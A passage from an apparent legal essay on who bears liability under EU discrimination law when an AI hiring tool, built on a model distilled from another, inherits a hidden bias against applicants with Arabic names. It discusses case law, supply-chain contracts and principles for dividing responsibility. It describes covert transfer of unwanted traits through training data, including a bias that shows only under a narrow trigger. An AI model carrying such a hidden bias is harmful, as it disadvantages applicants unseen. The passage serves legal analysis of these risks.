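Amina's best claim is against the employer. EU directives prohibit discrimination in recruitment on grounds of ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The ban also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. An employer can be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate or know about the bias. In *Dekker* (1990), a case about a pregnant applicant, the Court of Justice held that liability for discrimination cannot depend on proof of fault, so the employer cannot defend itself by blaming the tool.

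The law also eases her burden of proof. If Amina establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But she has trouble establishing such facts because she sees only her own rejection. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born software developer whom a company had rejected twice asked whether it had hired someone else and on what basis. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count towards the presumption of discrimination. The most useful evidence for Amina would be a comparison of names by C, by a researcher or by an equality body.

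Compensation may be modest. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a case about sex discrimination, the Court allowed national law to limit compensation to three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination. If ten people were shortlisted for one position, the employer could often argue that Amina would not have got the job anyway.

EU discrimination law does not clearly apply to companies further up the supply chain. The directive on ethnic origin applies to "all persons" in relation to access to employment, so a court might extend it to C, but national laws usually direct such claims at the employer. The employer can try to recover its loss from C under their contract, and C can try to recover from B. But each supplier's terms may limit or exclude its liability, so the cost could stay with the employer, which knew the least about how the model was trained.

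### Dividing responsibility for a trait nobody could see

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties among companies in an AI supply chain: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability (the ability to prevent harm). He argues that together they spread duties fairly and stop companies from blaming one another. The principles are harder to apply when neither A nor B could see the trait in the data.

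If responsibility follows control, B is mainly responsible for the transfer and C for the harm. B chose the teacher, the base model and the training settings, and an unrelated base model would have made hidden transfer much less likely. But this control was of little use if A kept its model's ancestry secret, because B could not have known that the two models were related. A controlled its own model but not B's training. C decided to use a model made for office work to judge people, and without that decision the bias might never have harmed an applicant.

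Foreseeability depends on how precisely one describes the harm. Neither A nor B could have predicted that answers about spreadsheets would lower the scores of people with Arabic names, but both could have known since 2025 that a student may acquire unwanted traits from harmless-looking data. That general warning is a good reason to keep records of teachers and base models, but a poor basis for holding A liable for every bias in every student. C and the employer could have foreseen the harm without knowing anything about inheritance, since discrimination is among the most obvious risks of a hiring tool.

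Ability to prevent the harm is the most useful principle here. According to a Berkeley risk-management profile cited by Teichmann, developers of the original model are often better placed than downstream companies to correct its behaviour. A could have removed the bias at its source and protected every student. But a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and A would have had to think of testing this one. C knew what its tool was for and could have found the bias for about $35, so C should bear most of the responsibility for this harm. That would change if A had known about the bias and kept quiet, or if B had given C false information about its teacher.

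These three principles may all fail if the bias is harder to find. Suppose the tool marks down Arabic names only when the CV also mentions evening classes. C's test of 860 CVs, though competent, might include only a few such CVs and miss the bias. Nobody could then have been expected to foresee or prevent the harm, and under a rule based on fault the applicant would bear the loss.

The benefit principle still applies in that case, because it does not depend on what anyone could have known. The employer saves staff time, C sells the tool and B collects licence fees, while A earned about $500. A would therefore bear only a token share of the responsibility, and the companies that profit from automated hiring would bear the rest.

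Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, proposes strict liability for false statements that AI models produce, based on pharmaceutical law. Under German law, a drug company can be liable for serious harm from its medicine even if nobody could have discovered the danger when the medicine went on sale. A similar rule for inherited traits would make C liable whether or not its tests could have found the bias. C could insure against that risk, and an insurer would have good reason to ask which other models had taught the tool's model.
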